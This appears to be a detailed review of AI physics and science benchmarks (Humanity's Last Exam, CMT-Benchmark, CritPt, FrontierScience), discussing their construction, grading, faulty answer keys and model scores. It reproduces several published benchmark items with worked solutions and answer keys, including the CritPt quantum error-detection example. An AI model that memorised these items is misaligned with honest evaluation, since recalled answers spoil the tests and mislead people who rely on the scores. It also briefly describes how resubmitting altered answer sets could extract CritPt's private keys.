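Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the repaired items and by 8 to 12 points on the full exam. For most of these models, the gain on the full exam is about 26% of the gain on the repaired items. If scores on the other items stayed the same, this ratio implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only items had their question or answer changed.

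The weaker models did much better on the repaired items than on the revised exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, scored 43.1% on the repaired items and 29.0% on the whole exam. Removing questions that models answered correctly would produce this pattern. Sound questions passed that filter because they were hard, but easy questions could pass if their answer keys were wrong, and correcting the keys made them easy again. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored almost the same on both sets.

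The gains may also come partly from the method. Models helped find suspicious questions and propose repairs, so the new answer keys may favor answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, but they had seen the models' answers. A team could test how much of the gain remains by solving the questions without this help. In 2026 experts also regraded the exam's physics questions as part of a review of six physics benchmarks.

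### HLE-Diamond

Models kept improving on the original exam despite its faults. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers the 2,158 text-only questions. Claude Fable 5 leads with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company's catalogue of tests, *AI Model Evaluations*, now lists the original exam as "legacy" and a new version, HLE-Diamond, as part of its main index.

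The exam's makers built HLE-Diamond by cleaning and refining the original questions with help from research communities. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies separate scores for the two halves, so readers can now see when a model recalls obscure facts well but reasons poorly, which a single total could hide. The company counts the benchmark towards the "General" part of its index, while the "Science" part has a physics benchmark and a set of computational research tasks.

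Models answer each question once, without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna compares the answers with the keys. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable, partly because 272 of the new questions include an image. Models that cannot process images receive only the text of these questions but are graded on all 1,000. The smaller size also makes scores less precise. A score near 55% on one half has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so two models must differ by about 6 points for an unpaired comparison to rule out chance.

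## CMT-Benchmark: condensed matter problems written against live models

Humanity's Last Exam relied on an open call for questions. For *CMT-Benchmark* (October 2025), a panel of physicists including Pan and Berg instead wrote 50 original problems in condensed matter theory, reviewed each other's work, and watched several models attempt each draft. Condensed matter theory explains how large numbers of interacting particles, such as the electrons in a solid, produce properties like magnetism and superconductivity. The number of possible quantum states grows exponentially with the number of particles, so theorists rely on simplified models and approximate numerical methods.

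### The 50 problems

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote problems that they would expect a strong graduate student or research assistant to answer. The set covers seven methods, plus a category called "Other" for building models and applying basic principles. The table gives the number of problems in each category, calculated from the published percentage scores.

| Category | What the method does | Problems |
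|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | replaces the forces between electrons with an average field | 5 |
| Exact diagonalization | solves a small system completely | 8 |
| Density matrix renormalization group | compresses the quantum state of a chain-like system | 4 |
| Quantum Monte Carlo | estimates quantum averages by random sampling | 6 |
| Variational Monte Carlo | samples a trial state and adjusts it to lower the energy | 2 |
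| Projected entangled pair states | builds a two-dimensional quantum state from a network of small arrays | 3 |
| Statistical mechanics | derives the behavior of large systems from probabilities | 6 |
| Other | building models and applying basic principles | 16 |

Many problems test judgment more than calculation. In one, the model must identify which quantities stay constant in a given system, and in another, which numerical methods can handle more than 200 spins efficiently. Pan and colleagues wanted such questions because a researcher has to recognise hopeless approaches before spending time on them.

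Answers can be numbers, formulas, operator expressions or multiple-choice selections. Most multiple-choice problems have more than five options, and several can be correct. Six options allow 63 selections, so a guess rarely succeeds.

### Drafting in a shared spreadsheet

The authors worked in a Google spreadsheet with a custom extension. An author entered a problem, its answer and a written explanation, and could check that the grading program was able to read the answer. The extension also ran the draft on GPT-4o and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and graded their replies. If any model answered correctly, the author revised the problem and tried again. Once all four failed, a second author checked the problem and solution before it entered the set.

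Everyone on the panel could see the models' results on every problem in real time and learn what kinds of question the models got wrong. The replies also exposed ambiguities, which authors could then remove. But a wrong reply can come from either a weak model or an unclear question, and an author who already has an answer in mind may not notice that the question is unclear. The reviewer could read the author's explanation from the start, so the reviewer did not have to solve the problem independently.

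### Grading operator expressions

TPBench excluded answers that its grading program could not compare reliably. Pan and colleagues instead extended their grader to cover operators, the basic notation of quantum many-body physics.

A model must write its final answer in a LaTeX box, using only variables that the problem defines. The grader reads only the last box in the reply and converts the formula to a SymPy expression. For an ordinary formula, it can then substitute numbers for the variables and compare the result with the answer key's.

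This does not work for operators, because their order can matter. For electrons of one spin direction on a single site, the operator c† adds an electron and c removes one. They obey the anticommutation rule

c c† + c† c = 1

If the key is 1 − c†c and a model answers c c†, the answer is correct because the rule makes the two expressions equal. But a grader that substituted 2 for c and 3 for c† would get −5 for the key and 6 for the model's answer, and would reject it. The same grader could also accept a wrong answer, because it would get 6 for both c†c and c c†, although on an empty site the first equals 0 and the second equals 1.

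The problem's author therefore tells the grader, but not the model, which symbols are operators. The grader keeps track of their order and applies the general rule for sites i and j,

c_i c_j† + c_j† c_i = δ_ij

where δ_ij is 1 for the same site and 0 for different sites. It does this until every c† stands to the left of every c, an arrangement called normal order. The answer c c† becomes 1 − c†c, and SymPy can confirm the match.

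One problem in the set, on the Hubbard model, shows why a grader needs the anticommutation rule. In this model, electrons hop between sites and repel each other with strength U when two share a site. The solver has to describe the down-spin electrons by their absences, which replaces c↓† with p↓, up to a sign. The number of down-spin electrons, c↓†c↓, then becomes p↓p↓†, or 1 − p↓†p↓ in normal order. A grader without the anticommutation rule could not tell that these two expressions are equal. If n counts the old particles and m the new ones, the repulsion U(n↑ − ½)(n↓ − ½) becomes the attraction −U(m↑ − ½)(m↓ − ½).

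Each answer counts as right or wrong, with no partial credit. The program could not read the answers to a small number of problems, so people graded those.

### Counting Goldstone modes

One published item concerns spins on a triangular lattice. Each spin is an arrow of fixed length that can point in any direction in space, and the energy is

H = −Σ J_ij S_i · S_j

The coupling J_ij is J on horizontal bonds and J′ on all others. The task is to find the number of gapless Goldstone modes at zero temperature, first for J > J′ > 0 and then for J < J′ < 0. The answer key lists 1 and 3, respectively.

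Rotating all the spins together does not change the energy, but in the ordered state the spins point in particular directions. Twisting these directions gradually across the lattice takes very little energy, approaching zero as the twist becomes more gradual. The resulting waves are gapless Goldstone modes. The number of modes does not always equal the number of broken symmetries, which are the independent rotations that change the ordered state.

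With positive couplings, the system is a ferromagnet and all spins point the same way, say along z. Rotations about z leave the state unchanged, while rotations about x and y tilt it. This suggests two modes. But a spin precesses like a spinning top, so a tilt towards x turns into a tilt towards y and back again. The two tilts are parts of one wave. In general, the number of modes is

n = (broken symmetries) − ½ · rank(ρ)

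where ρ is a matrix with one row and one column for each broken symmetry. Its entries are the average values of the commutators of the corresponding rotation generators, such as S_x S_y − S_y S_x = iS_z (in units where ħ = 1). A ferromagnet has a net spin along z, so the matrix has rank 2, and n = 2 − 1 = 1.

Negative couplings favor opposite directions on neighboring sites, which is impossible for all three corners of a triangle. The spins compromise by forming a spiral. If φ is the angle by which they turn along a diagonal bond, they turn by 2φ along a horizontal one, and the energy per site is

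E(φ) = |J| cos 2φ + 2|J′| cos φ

The minimum is at cos φ = −|J′| / (2|J|). For |J′| = |J|/2, the spins turn by about 104° along diagonal bonds and 209° along horizontal ones. The spins lie in a plane but not along a single line, so every rotation in space changes the state, and three symmetries are broken. The spins add up to zero, so ρ vanishes and all three modes remain.

Physicists are still studying the waves in such magnets. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking in the Heisenberg antiferromagnet on a triangular lattice* (Pradenas, Adamyan and Tchernyshyov, 2025) describes an overlooked symmetry in the version with equal couplings. This symmetry gives the version's spin waves an additional quantum number.

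The item calls the spins "classical" and gives their energy, but leaves the assumed equation of motion unstated. A question on the PhysicsOverflow forum, *What is Goldstone's theorem for classical, purely thermodynamic systems?*, points out that a related model, the classical XY model, has no dynamics of its own. If only the energy matters, a ferromagnet has two independent soft tilts, and 2 is a defensible answer. Most specialists would probably assume precession, which makes the key the more natural reading.

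Ansari, Sun and colleagues may have later amended the item. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they found faults in 30 of the 50 problems and repaired 29. The paper prints only one of these repairs, to a different problem, and does not list the others.

### Scores in 2025

Pan and colleagues tested 17 models without tools. GPT-5 did best, solving 15 of the 50 problems (30%), followed by o3 with 26% and GPT-5-mini with 24%. No other model reached 20%, and the average was 11.4%. All 17 models failed on 18 of the problems, and another eight were each solved by only one model.

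The published margin of ±2.1 points on the average score reflects how much the 17 models differ from one another. It does not include the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which is about 13 points either way for GPT-5's score.

Every model scored zero on variational Monte Carlo, which Pan and colleagues count among the persistent gaps in models' abilities. But this category has only two problems. In one published example, a trial wave function ψ(x) changes when the lattice rotates by 90°, and the solver must select the constructions that restore the symmetry. With R as the rotation, the options are:

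- (a) Σ ψ(Rⁿx)
- (b) Π ψ(Rⁿx)
- (c) Σ ψ(Rx)
- (d) Σ (−1)ⁿ ψ(Rⁿx)
- (e) Σ exp(iπn²) ψ(Rⁿx)

Options (a) and (b) combine all four rotated versions equally, so a further rotation leaves them unchanged. Option (c) only repeats one rotated version. The last two options are identical, since exp(iπn²) equals (−1)ⁿ for every whole number n, and both change sign under a rotation. Solvers will reject them if they want the function to stay exactly the same, but accept them if they remember that an overall sign has no physical effect. Without partial credit, this choice alone can make the whole answer wrong.

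Pan and colleagues concluded that the models of 2025 could not function as research assistants. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 61% on the original problems using tools, according to Ansari and colleagues.

### Why the models failed, according to the authors

Pan and colleagues offer four explanations, mainly based on replies from the four models in the spreadsheet. These are impressions from individual cases, not error counts like those for QFT-Bench, and some cases support them better than others.

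Models often made mistakes when turning a problem's words into algebra or geometry, such as writing down the operator expression for a "fermionic Hubbard model near half-filling on a Kagome lattice", which a specialist can do readily. In one case study, the problem is to find the energy per site of a charge density wave, a regular pattern of high and low electron density, on a half-filled triangular lattice. Two electrons on the same site repel with strength U₀, and electrons on neighboring sites repel with strength U₁. All three Gemini models chose a pattern in which a third of the sites are empty, a third hold one electron and a third hold two, which has energy U₀/3 + 2U₁. The answer in the key is U₁/2, the energy of alternating stripes of empty and singly occupied sites.

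However, the stripes contain only half an electron per site. When a site can hold two electrons of opposite spin, half filling normally means one electron per site. At that density, a state without doubly occupied sites has one electron on every site and therefore no density wave. The Gemini models' pattern then has the lowest possible energy if U₀ is less than 3U₁, a condition that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in its reply. For larger U₀, the uniform state has lower energy. As the paper describes it, this problem seems to have a wrong answer key or an unusual definition of half filling, so it is poor evidence that the models are weak at geometry.

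Another case study supports the diagnosis better. The task is to count the separate pieces of the Fermi surface (the boundary in momentum space between occupied and empty states) for electrons on a square lattice with alternating magnetic flux. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the energy formula for a lattice without flux. GPT-4o left position coordinates in a formula that should depend only on momentum.

**Applying symmetry.** CMT-Benchmark gives the example of an Ising model, in which spins point up or down along one axis and neighbors prefer to align. Flipping all the spins leaves the energy unchanged, and at low temperature the system can break this symmetry by settling into one of the two directions. A field along the axis removes the symmetry by favoring one direction, but some language models still predicted a symmetry-breaking transition. This example is also doubtful, because Ansari and colleagues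 later repaired what appears to be the same problem. The original did not say whether the field along the axis was zero, and the new answer key accepts a transition when it is.

The clearer failure came on a problem about a 3 × 3 lattice. The task was to count the blocks into which the listed symmetries divide the quantum states, without assuming any other symmetries. But Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed a fixed number of electrons, which is common in textbooks but does not hold in standard descriptions of superconductors. Pan and colleagues observed that models tend to replace a hard problem with a more familiar one, much as they did on TPBench and QFT-Bench.

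Models sometimes applied rules of thumb where judgment was needed. Quantum Monte Carlo works with weighted random samples. In some systems the weights have different signs and nearly cancel, so the number of samples required grows exponentially. This is called the sign problem, and it is the method's best-known limitation. When Pan and colleagues asked what made a particular calculation inefficient, models often blamed the sign problem even though the system did not have one. Once the prompt ruled it out, some models found the real bottleneck. Those models could evidently do the analysis but had not checked whether the usual explanation applied.

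The same pattern appears in the models' answers to a problem about a self-propelled particle. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem relates a system's response to a small push to its spontaneous fluctuations. Self-propelled particles often violate it because they constantly use energy. In this problem, the particle moves at a fixed speed v₀ in a direction u, and a potential V only turns it. If the probability of finding the particle at a given position is proportional to exp(−V/T), its motion changes that probability at a relative rate of v₀ u·∇V/T, and its turning changes it at the same rate with the opposite sign. These changes cancel, so the distribution stays constant, as it would in equilibrium, and the theorem holds. All four models answered that the theorem fails, citing general facts about self-propelled particles without working through this cancellation.

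**Missing a useful mapping.** Some problems become easy once the solver recognises a simpler system behind them, such as particles that do not interact. Pan and colleagues do not link this failure to a specific problem, but one published problem shows how such a mapping can help. It asks for the number of ground states of an open chain of N spins, where N is even and neighbors are coupled alternately through their x and y components. A standard transformation replaces each spin with two Majorana operators, each of which is half of an ordinary fermion. Only one operator from each spin appears in the energy, and these N operators describe particles that do not interact, with a single lowest-energy state. The N unused operators pair up into N/2 fermion states that can each be empty or full without changing the energy, so the chain has 2^(N/2) ground states.

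### How much the filter lowered the scores

The table compares models that authors used in the spreadsheet with models that played no part in the selection.

| Model | In the spreadsheet | Correct out of 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | 15 | 30% |
| o3 | no | 13 | 26% |
| o4-mini | no | 9 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 7 | 14% |
| Llama Maverick | no | 6 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | yes | 5 | 10% |
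| Claude 4.0 Opus | no | 5 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 2 | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 2 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 2 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 1 | 2% |

The four spreadsheet models had failed every problem before it entered the set, yet they gave 15 correct answers in the final test. Chance probably explains some of these. A model that solves a problem half the time can fail a single screening attempt and then succeed on the next try. Authors or reviewers may also have clarified some problems after the models failed them.

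The filter may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by several points. The model trailed GPT-5 by 16 points on CMT-Benchmark, but by less than 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, where neither model took part in the screening. With only 50 problems, a 16-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes failed to put its answer in the required box, which may have lowered its score further.

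GPT-5's lead does not seem to depend on its absence from the spreadsheet. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that GPT-5 also came first among models without extra tools on another set of research problems, scoring 4.0%.

The five Claude models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama Maverick, which were not used for screening, also did badly. They averaged 6.9%, slightly less than the 7.5% average of the four screening models. Screening could still explain some of these low scores, since problems that four models fail are likely to be hard for similar models. Testing all 17 models on the first drafts of the problems would separate this effect from the difficulty of the field, but Pan and colleagues do not report such a test.

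Textbook problems in the same field were also hard for the models of 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues collected more than 520 of them in *CMPhysBench*, and the best model reached 29% accuracy. Models therefore scored low in condensed matter physics even when the problems were not written against live models, although the two benchmarks use different graders and either may contain errors in its answer key.

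As with Humanity's Last Exam, the filter may also have raised the share of faulty problems. The 18 problems that no model solved may therefore include some of the hardest in the set and some with wrong answer keys, and readers can't tell which are which from the 2025 scores.

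## CritPt: unpublished problems with answers that resist guessing

More than 50 physicists wrote the 71 challenges in CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test, pronounced "critical point") from their own research. The fields include condensed matter, quantum physics, astrophysics, nuclear physics, fluid dynamics and biophysics. Zhu and colleagues avoided selecting problems by whether models failed them, whereas the physicists behind CMT-Benchmark kept only problems that four models had failed.

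Each challenge imitates a small research project for a junior researcher. A setup section explains the background and assumptions, as a supervisor might, and a question asks for a final result. Every challenge also has two to four checkpoints, 190 in all, which are smaller questions about an intermediate step, a simpler version or a special case. Zhu and colleagues published one challenge and its three checkpoints with answers as an example, leaving 70 challenges and 187 checkpoints for testing.

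### How the physicists wrote the problems

All contributors and reviewers had a doctorate in physics or were working towards one. Each contributor first spent at least an hour with the coordinators learning about language models and the rules for problems, then drafted a problem with a solution that was often more detailed than a journal paper. Most drafts went through three or more rounds of revision, and the most complex went through up to ten. Researchers from neighboring areas then reviewed the problem, other physicists checked the algebra, and a science writer edited the text. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average, so the whole set took more than 2,800 hours.

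Contributors could try their drafts on leading models, and the team read the replies to find ambiguous wording and loopholes. The team did not select problems because a particular model got them wrong. CritPt should therefore be less affected by the problem seen in Humanity's Last Exam, where keeping only the questions that models failed raised the share of wrong answer keys. CritPt's problems still contained errors, which the team corrected in a second version in 2026.

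Zhu and colleagues wanted the problems to be "search-proof", meaning that a model cannot find the answer on the web. Problem writers can change the conditions of a published result, apply a known method to a new system, or ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out, such as the formula for a curve it plots. Judging by its title, the challenge "Rayleigh-Darcy convection with mixed boundary conditions" appears to vary a classic problem, in which a fluid in a porous material starts to circulate when heated from below. The point at which circulation starts depends on the boundary conditions, so a textbook value for different conditions would be wrong.

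CritPt also asks for "guess-resistant" answers, such as long formulas or precise decimals, which a model is very unlikely to hit by chance. By contrast, the Goldstone problem in CMT-Benchmark has the answer 1 and 3, so a model that picked two whole numbers from 0 to 3 at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

### The example: detecting errors in a quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and its operations sometimes cause errors in them. There are three basic kinds of error. X swaps a qubit's 0 and 1, Z reverses the sign of the 1 part, and Y does both. An error-detecting code spreads information over extra qubits so that measurements can reveal errors, although they don't show how to correct them.

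The example uses a code that stores two logical qubits in four physical ones and has two checks, XXXX and ZZZZ. An undamaged state gives +1 for both. If either gives −1, the experimenter discards the run. Only the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1, can introduce errors. Each of its two qubits can have an X, Y or Z error or no error, which makes 16 combinations, 15 of them errors. After every CNOT, each error occurs with probability p/15, so the total error probability is p.

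**Checkpoint 1.** The circuit uses two CNOTs to prepare two separate Bell pairs. A Bell pair is two qubits in the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩) / √2

The task is to find the fidelity, which here is the probability that all four qubits end up in the intended state. Three of the 15 errors leave a Bell pair unchanged. XX swaps the two terms of the sum, ZZ reverses the sign of |11⟩ twice, and YY changes only the overall sign, which has no physical effect. The other 12 errors turn the pair into a different state. Each pair therefore survives with probability 1 − 12p/15, and since the pairs are independent, the fidelity is

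F = (1 − 12p/15)²

For an error rate of 1% per gate, this is 98.4%.

**Checkpoint 2.** The circuit is the same, but now the operator discards runs that fail a check, and the question concerns the remaining runs. There are three wrong states that a Bell pair can end up in, and four of the 12 harmful errors lead to each, so each has probability 4p/15. If only one pair is damaged, or if the two pairs are in different wrong states, at least one check fails. If both are in the same wrong state, their effects on the checks cancel and the damage goes unnoticed. The probability of this is

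3 · (4p/15)² = 16p²/75

Adding the probability of no damage gives the share of runs that pass, 1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75, so the fidelity is

F = 1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75)

At an error rate of 1%, discarding about 1.6% of the runs raises the fidelity from 98.4% to 99.998%.

In the full challenge, the circuit prepares a different logical state and needs five CNOTs. Three of them link the four qubits of the code in a chain, and two connect a fifth qubit that tests whether the first and last qubits of the code agree. In the checkpoints, an error stayed within its pair, but here it can spread. If an error in the first CNOT flips its control qubit, the next CNOT copies the flip to another qubit. The two flips together pass both of the code's checks but change the stored information. The fifth qubit detects them unless a second error flips its reading back.

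With 16 possibilities after each of five gates, there are 16⁵, or 1,048,576, combinations of errors. A program can go through them all, but there is also a short solution by hand. The given noise is equivalent to applying one of all 16 combinations at random, including the harmless one, with probability 16p/15. When this happens, any check that depends on one of the gate's qubits comes out as +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each gate that a check depends on therefore multiplies the average result of the check by

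λ = 1 − 16p/15

A run counts only if XXXX, ZZZZ and the fifth qubit all give +1. The probability of this is the average of eight terms, which are the number 1, the average results of the three checks, and the average results of their four possible products. Tracing the checks and their products back through the circuit shows that one depends on four gates and six depend on all five, so

P(accepted) = (1 + λ⁴ + 6λ⁵) / 8

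Adding two checks for the stored information gives, by the same method,

P(accepted but wrong) = 3 (1 − λ²)(1 − λ³) / 32

The fidelity is 1 minus the ratio of the second probability to the first. Expanding this expression gives the published answer key, which contains two fifth-degree polynomials in p with coefficients such as 253,952/50,625. At an error rate of 1%, the fidelity is 99.993%.

CritPt gives credit only for the exact answer, not for the approximation 1 − 16p²/25, which is close to the fidelity for small p and much easier to find. At an error rate of 1%, this approximation underestimates the remaining error by only 3%, which would be good enough for many purposes in a laboratory.

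The example also shows why problem statements have to be precise. Some physicists count the harmless combination as part of the noise and give each of the 16 combinations a probability of p/16. Under that convention, the answer to the first checkpoint would be (1 − 3p/4)². If the setup had specified only "depolarizing noise of strength p", both answers would have been defensible.

Without tools, GPT-5 solved both of these checkpoints in all five attempts but failed the full challenge every time. When it could run code, it solved the challenge in four of five attempts. Evidently its physics knowledge was sufficient, but without code it failed to keep track of the errors. With both code and web search, it succeeded in only two of five attempts, though with so few attempts this difference could easily be chance. An expert who read the replies noted that GPT-5 often ran code when a calculation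 by hand would have been simpler.

### How the grading works

CritPt separates solving a problem from formatting the answer. The model first writes a full solution in ordinary text and formulas. A second prompt then gives it a Python template and asks it to fill in the answer without further reasoning. Zhu and colleagues chose this procedure because converting formulas into code too early can distort the solution, and because models format their answers inconsistently. The grader runs the completed template and compares its output with the answer key in one of three ways:

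- It accepts a number within a tolerance that the problem's author has set. If the exact value is known, the default is agreement to 12 significant digits, so 0.3333 would not count as 1/3.
- For formulas, it uses SymPy to test whether the two expressions are equal. Some problems have additional routines for cases in which SymPy's standard simplification is not enough. The compact solution in λ should therefore count as equal to the long polynomials in the key.
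- It runs Python functions on test cases chosen by physicists, including extreme ones, and compares the results.

If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right. The program must normally finish within 30 seconds, although authors can allow more time for heavy calculations. No model judges the answers, which removes one source of inconsistent grading. The derivation does not affect the grade, as in TPBench's main results.

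Zhu and colleagues keep the 70 test answers on a private server. Developers run their models on the challenges and submit the answers, and the server returns the percentage correct. It accepts only complete sets of 70 answers and allows ten submissions per account per day. These limits make it harder to extract the answers, but they don't prevent it. A developer could change one answer and resubmit the set, and the score would rise by 1.4 percentage points if the new answer were right and the old one wrong. Because the answers resist guessing, this would mostly help someone who already had a good candidate answer.

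### Scores in 2025

Each model attempted every challenge five times. The table gives the average share of correct answers (mean@5) and the share of challenges that a model solved in at least four of five attempts. Models worked through the checkpoints in order. For these, the table gives mean@5 both when a model relied on its own earlier answers and when it received the correct answer to each checkpoint before starting the next.

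| Model | Challenges, mean@5 | Challenges solved at least 4 times | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code and web | 12.6% | 10.0% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5, code | 10.6% | 8.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 1.4% | 0% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 0% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
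| Claude Opus 4 | 0.3% | 0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

GPT-5 needed to reason at length to do much of this. In a setting that didn't let it reason before answering, it solved none of the challenges and 2.6% of the checkpoints.

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5's score without tools as 4.0%, or 14 correct answers in 350 attempts. The later score of 5.7% means 20 correct answers. Each challenge has five attempts, so the increase of six must come from at least two challenges. A corrected answer key or a more tolerant grader for two challenges could explain the change, as could a new run of the model. When a model solves so few problems, a few answers can change its score considerably.

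Every score fell under the stricter measure, and Zhu and colleagues concluded from this that models were unreliable. GPT-5's results can be read more favorably. Without tools, it solved three challenges at least four times each, and these account for at least 12 of its 20 correct answers. With code, it solved six challenges that often, and these account for at least 24 of 37. GPT-5 could do few of the challenges, but most of its correct answers came from those it solved reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example of unreliability, since it gave seven correct answers but solved no challenge more than three times.

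GPT-5's answers are still not safe to use, because a physicist with a new problem can't tell in advance whether it is one of the few the model can solve. Physicists on the project who tried models in their own research found the models occasionally right on small, well-defined tasks. Checking a long, plausible answer sometimes took these physicists longer than solving the problem themselves would have.

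GPT-5 gave 37 correct answers with code alone and seven more when it could also search the web, but with search it used eleven times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Zhu and colleagues take the small gain as evidence that the problems cannot be solved by searching. The result supports this, but it would be the same if GPT-5 searched badly.

Giving GPT-5 the correct answers to earlier checkpoints raised its checkpoint score by 4.7 points. The first checkpoint of each challenge has no earlier answers, so the whole gain came from the other 117 checkpoints, where it amounts to about 7.5 points. Some of GPT-5's failures therefore followed from its own earlier mistakes. But it still failed four out of five checkpoints when given the correct answers, so most of the difficulty lay in the individual steps. The correct answers may also have hinted at the method, in which case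 earlier mistakes had a smaller effect than the gain suggests.

### From 5.7% to 35.7%

By late November 2026, the highest score on the original problems had risen to 35.7%, which Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2 without an agent harness. This is equivalent to solving 25 of the 70 challenges every time. GPT-5's score of 5.7%, also without tools, is equivalent to solving four.

More computation no longer made a clear difference for Fable 5.2, the leading model. It scored 32.9% at its third-highest effort setting, 35.7% at the second-highest and 35.4% at the highest. The top two scores differ by about one correct answer in 350.

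Some of the remaining 64.3% reflects faults in the original problem statements and answer keys rather than mistakes by the model. Anthropic was already using a corrected version by 1 September 2026, when its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed "CritPT-Corrected" among its capability tests. In their 2026 review of physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues also checked 56 of the challenges.

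### CritPt v2

CritPt v2 is a later revision by the benchmark's original team. They reviewed the 70 test challenges with other physicists and corrected errors, typos and problem statements that left out necessary information.

The way Artificial Analysis runs the test changed as well:

| | Original CritPt | CritPt v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | original wording | corrected wording and keys |
| Tools | no agent harness | Python with scientific libraries, no internet |
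| Length of a run | no tool use | up to 50 turns |
| Highest known score | 35.7% | at least 42.9% |

The last figure follows from how the company chose a harder subset of the problems. When v2 came out, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 42.9% on the full set. Even the weakest of the seven did better on v2 than the best model did on the original problems.

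It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the corrections. Code alone nearly doubled GPT-5's score in 2025, and the new setup also lets models test and revise a calculation over many turns. An evaluator would have to run the same model on both versions with the same tools to isolate the effect of the corrections.

The 30 challenges that all seven models solved probably have correct answer keys, since all 35 attempts at each matched the stored answer.

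In November 2026, the CritPt team also made the grader more robust, and Artificial Analysis regraded all models on v2. This suggests the grader had been mishandling some answers even after the problems were corrected. A model can also score zero without making a physics mistake, if it runs out of turns before submitting an answer or its provider's safety filter blocks the reply.

### The 40 hardest problems

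Artificial Analysis removed the 30 solved challenges because they no longer separated the leading models and would have narrowed the gaps between their scores. It uses the other 40 as the hard subset, which makes up 10% of its overall index of model intelligence. The choice of problems is fixed and private.

Scores on the hard subset are much lower than scores on all of v2. If a model still solves the 30 easy challenges every time and a share h of its attempts at the other 40 succeed, its score on the full set is

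(30 + 40h) / 70

| Hard subset | All of CritPt v2 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42.9% |
| 25% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 71.4% |
| 75% | 85.7% |

A model that solves half of the hard subset thus solves more than 70% of the revised benchmark, so comparing its 50% with the 35.7% on the original set would understate the difference.

"Hard" also covers a wide range of difficulty. A challenge stayed in the subset if even one of the seven models missed it in one of five attempts, so the models may have solved some of the 40 in nearly every attempt and others in none.

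Like filtering by failure, this selection concentrates any remaining wrong answer keys in the hard subset, because a challenge with a wrong key would almost never be among the 30 that every model solved. If four of the 70 revised keys were still wrong, they would make up 5.7% of the full set but 10% of the hard subset, where a model that always gave the true answer would score 90%. Scores on the hard subset are also less precise because it has fewer problems. At a score of 50% with one attempt per problem, the standard error is 7.9 points for 40 problems and 6.0 points for 70.

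## FrontierScience, PRL-Bench and PHYRD: grading a derivation by rubric

CritPt grades only the final answer, so a model that makes one slip at the end of a long calculation scores zero, the same as a model that never found the method. This kind of grading also excludes many questions that scientists ask, such as why a new polymer conducts electricity, because a program cannot compare an explanation with a stored formula. Some benchmarks therefore have a rubric for each problem. A model judge awards points for each item in the rubric, whereas TPBench's judge gave one grade for the whole solution.

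### The two parts of FrontierScience

FrontierScience has an Olympiad part with short answers and a Research part graded by rubric. Wang and colleagues recruited 42 former olympiad medallists and national team coaches to write the first part, and 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors to write the second. The public set has 100 Olympiad questions, mostly in physics and chemistry, and 60 Research tasks, split equally among physics, chemistry and biology. The writers reworked an Olympiad question if one of OpenAI's internal models answered it correctly, and dropped or heavily changed a Research task if a model scored highly on its rubric.

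One Olympiad chemistry question asks for five compounds in a chain of reactions. The fourth has two carbon atoms, no hydrogen and a molar mass of 300 grams per mole. It forms in a reaction that adds nitro groups (NO₂), each with a molar mass of 46 grams per mole. Since 2 × 12 + 6 × 46 = 300, the compound is hexanitroethane. It then loses N₂O₄, the equivalent of two nitro groups, and becomes tetranitroethylene. The clues determine the compounds, so a short answer key is enough to grade the response.

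Short answer keys are harder to write in biology. One question describes cells that make a shortened version of an RNA molecule after treatment with the drug camptothecin. When the cells also receive the drug trichostatin A, most of the RNA has its full length. The question asks what mainly controls which version the cells make, and the key is the speed of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Camptothecin slows the enzyme, while trichostatin A loosens the packing of the DNA and can let the enzyme move faster. A judge has to accept many wordings of this answer, and also decide whether to accept answers such as "how tightly the DNA is packed", which arguably describes the same cause.

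For the Research part, each task has a 10-point rubric, and a model needs at least 7 points to pass. Wang and colleagues asked for independent items with clear conditions for credit, and for human and model graders' totals to differ by no more than half a point. For the published scores, the judge is GPT-5, which receives the problem, the rubric and the answer, checks each item and returns a total. It is instructed to follow the rubric even where the rubric seems wrong.

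### A chemistry answer that earns part of the points

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a graded answer to a question about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped dye molecules in which four nitrogen atoms bridge the units of the ring. The task is to explain how chemists can modify these nitrogens in a nickel phthalocyanine and how this changes the molecule's properties.

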